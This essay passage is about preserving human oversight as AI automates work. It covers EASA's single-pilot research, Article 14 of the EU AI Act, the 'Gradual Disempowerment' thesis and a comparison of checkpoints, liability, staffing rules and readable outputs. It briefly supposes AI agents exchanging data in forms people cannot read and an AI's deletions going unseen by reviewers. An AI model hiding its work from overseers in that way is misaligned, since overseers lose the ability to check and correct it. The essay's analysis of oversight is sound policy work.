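
Long-distance airliners of the 1940s and 1950s often had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Better voice radio made the radio operator unnecessary, and onboard navigation equipment replaced the navigator. From the early 1980s, computers that monitored the engines and other systems replaced the flight engineer. The pilots took over what remained of each job.

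Regulators still require two pilots on large airliners, although autopilots have long done most of the flying. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has studied reducing the crew, either by letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other stays at the controls or by having a single pilot fly the whole trip. For EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the risks of both options in *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*.

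EASA concluded that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot during the cruise is as safe as two, given current cockpits and the limits of the research. According to AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the agency will need more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot flights on large airliners. In a paper for the UN's aviation agency, the international pilots' federation IFALPA lists the main risks as workload, fatigue, security, pilot illness, and problems that grow into errors because nobody else catches them.

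EASA found that nobody can yet show that one pilot is as safe as two. It did not find that one pilot is unsafe, but the rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the second pilot. In most offices, an employer can remove a reviewer without meeting a similar requirement.

The pilots' organizations also have jobs to protect. In its *Safety Starts With 2* campaign, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls smaller crews cost-cutting and expects the same cost-cutting to reach the cabin, the ramp and the control tower next. But EASA has no such jobs to protect, and its conclusion supports the pilots on safety, at least for now.

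Better cockpits could reopen the question. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation, and that developers showed cockpit systems in Cologne in September. That same month, the US regulator withdrew permission to fly some Cessna Citation jets with one pilot. It cited safety concerns and widespread violations of the earlier rules, according to Godlewski (2026) in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*.

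Airline pilots can switch off the autopilot, they practice emergencies in simulators, and they share the passengers' risk. A rule requiring two reviewers in an office would not by itself give those reviewers comparable authority, training, or personal risk.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more than a person's presence. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must provide these systems in a way that enables the people who oversee them to:

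- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

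None of these duties applies yet. They are now due to apply from December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for complying were late. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Companies no longer have to ensure that employees know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support their learning.

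Article 14 protects the veto most clearly. It requires systems that make knowledge possible, but it sets no minimum number of staff or time per case, so the firm in the invented example could probably comply with 5-minute reviews. The person reading the sales report could have a stop button and a good manual and still not learn about the deleted refunds. On a strict reading, enabling people to detect anomalies might require the firm to show them the deletions. The standards, most of which are still in development, may settle this.

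The Effective Altruism Forum essay objects that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses the problems with human oversight. The first objection is unfair, since Article 14 names automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't give a reviewer more time or better evidence. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the person in the loop needs "a real job", and that oversight costs a little at first and saves much more later. The firm gets those savings only if it would have had to pay for the errors.

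### The argument that institutions need people's work

People's work may also give them influence over whole economies and governments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people for two reasons. The first is that people put deliberate pressure on them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to work, pay taxes, and staff offices and armies, so they have reason to keep people educated and reasonably content.

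If AI does most of that work, the second reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. Deliberate pressure weakens too, because strikes are less effective, people account for a smaller share of spending, and a government with automated police does not have to worry that officers will refuse an order. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, because firms and countries that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't.

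If wages disappear, having the government hand out the wealth that AI produces can also backfire, because people would then depend on the government more than it depends on them.

By this argument, entrenchment matters for politics as well as pay, because people who do necessary work can refuse to do it. But their number matters too. A few thousand accountants who sign AI-prepared audits could bargain for themselves but would give the public little influence. In Restrepo's model, wages hold up while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. That resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less say in decisions.

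One reply is that the process would be interrupted. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. Widespread job losses might lead to new laws long before voters lost the power to demand them. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and countries that hold back to fall behind. It is unclear which force would win. The outcome probably depends on how quickly the jobs disappear, because a sudden loss is easier to organize against than a slow one.

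Institutions also serve many people whose work they don't need. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, who vote, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. These examples show that voting can protect people who don't work, at least for decades. They are weaker evidence about a world where hardly anyone works, since pensioners live among workers whose taxes the state needs, and Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

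People might instead keep their influence by owning shares in the companies that run AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people prosperous, but they cite an argument that ownership is not enough to hold power when the economy changes quickly. For example, the English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

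The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of people's influence comes from their work. Oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides their revenue.

### What different measures would preserve

Rules and design choices can protect a post, a veto or knowledge, but few protect all of them.

| Measure | Post | Veto | Knowledge | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory checkpoint | Yes, at that point | Yes | Only with enough time and evidence | Approval becomes a habit |
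| Liability for the firm | Only while people check better than machines | Not directly | Gives the firm a reason to pay for it | The harm is hard to trace, or the firm can't pay |
| Staffing rule | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, if the person does real work | New kinds of firms fall outside it |
| Readable intermediate outputs | No | Not by itself | Yes, for anyone who reads them | Nobody reads them |

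A mandatory checkpoint would help most in long chains. In the ten-task example, a second check after task five would cut missed errors from 55 to about 28 per 1,000 runs, assuming the person checks equally well at both points. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches is such a checkpoint, and it requires each person to confirm the match separately so that one can't simply copy the other. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless expect limits on AI's autonomy to be mostly stopgaps. A more burdensome rule creates a stronger incentive to get around it.

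Liability can give employers their own reason to allow enough time for review. If the firm in the review example had to pay the full $10,000 for each missed error, it would choose the 20-minute review without any rule about time. The firm has to bear the liability, because putting it on a reviewer who can't slow down would recreate the moral crumple zone. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms bear rare but very large losses, and they expect firms to compete on their ability to insure and guarantee what AI does. But a firm that pays for errors has no reason to prefer a human checker to a better machine, so liability protects customers more reliably than it protects human control.

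Staffing rules protect jobs most directly, and those for airline cockpits have lasted for decades. They suit jobs that regulators can define and inspect, such as a pilot's. A rule requiring two data scientists in every analytics department would not affect a new company that sells analysis done by AI and has no such department.

Readable intermediate outputs let people check the intermediate steps in a chain without stopping it at every task. In the sales example, AI would save a list of the deleted records with the reason for each deletion. Suppose the company produces 2,000 reports a month, and a person checks every intermediate output for 100 of them, chosen at random. If the same mistake affects 5 percent of the reports, and the person recognizes it nine times out of ten, they have about a 99 percent chance of finding it at least once that month. A mistake that affects only one report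 in 2,000 would probably go unnoticed.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be easy for people to understand, so that people can still find their way in law and science without AI's help. Readable outputs also make other measures work better, since a reviewer at a checkpoint needs something to examine and a court needs records to establish who or what caused a harm. But AI agents might work faster if they passed data to one another in forms people can't read, so firms would probably need pressure to keep the records readable.

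People also need to be able to recognize mistakes in AI's work. Someone who has never removed bad records by hand may not see why a list of AI's deletions is wrong, and employers are hiring fewer of the beginners who would learn this by doing it. Employers could have people regularly do some of the automated tasks themselves and compare the results with AI's, much as pilots practice handling failures in simulators.
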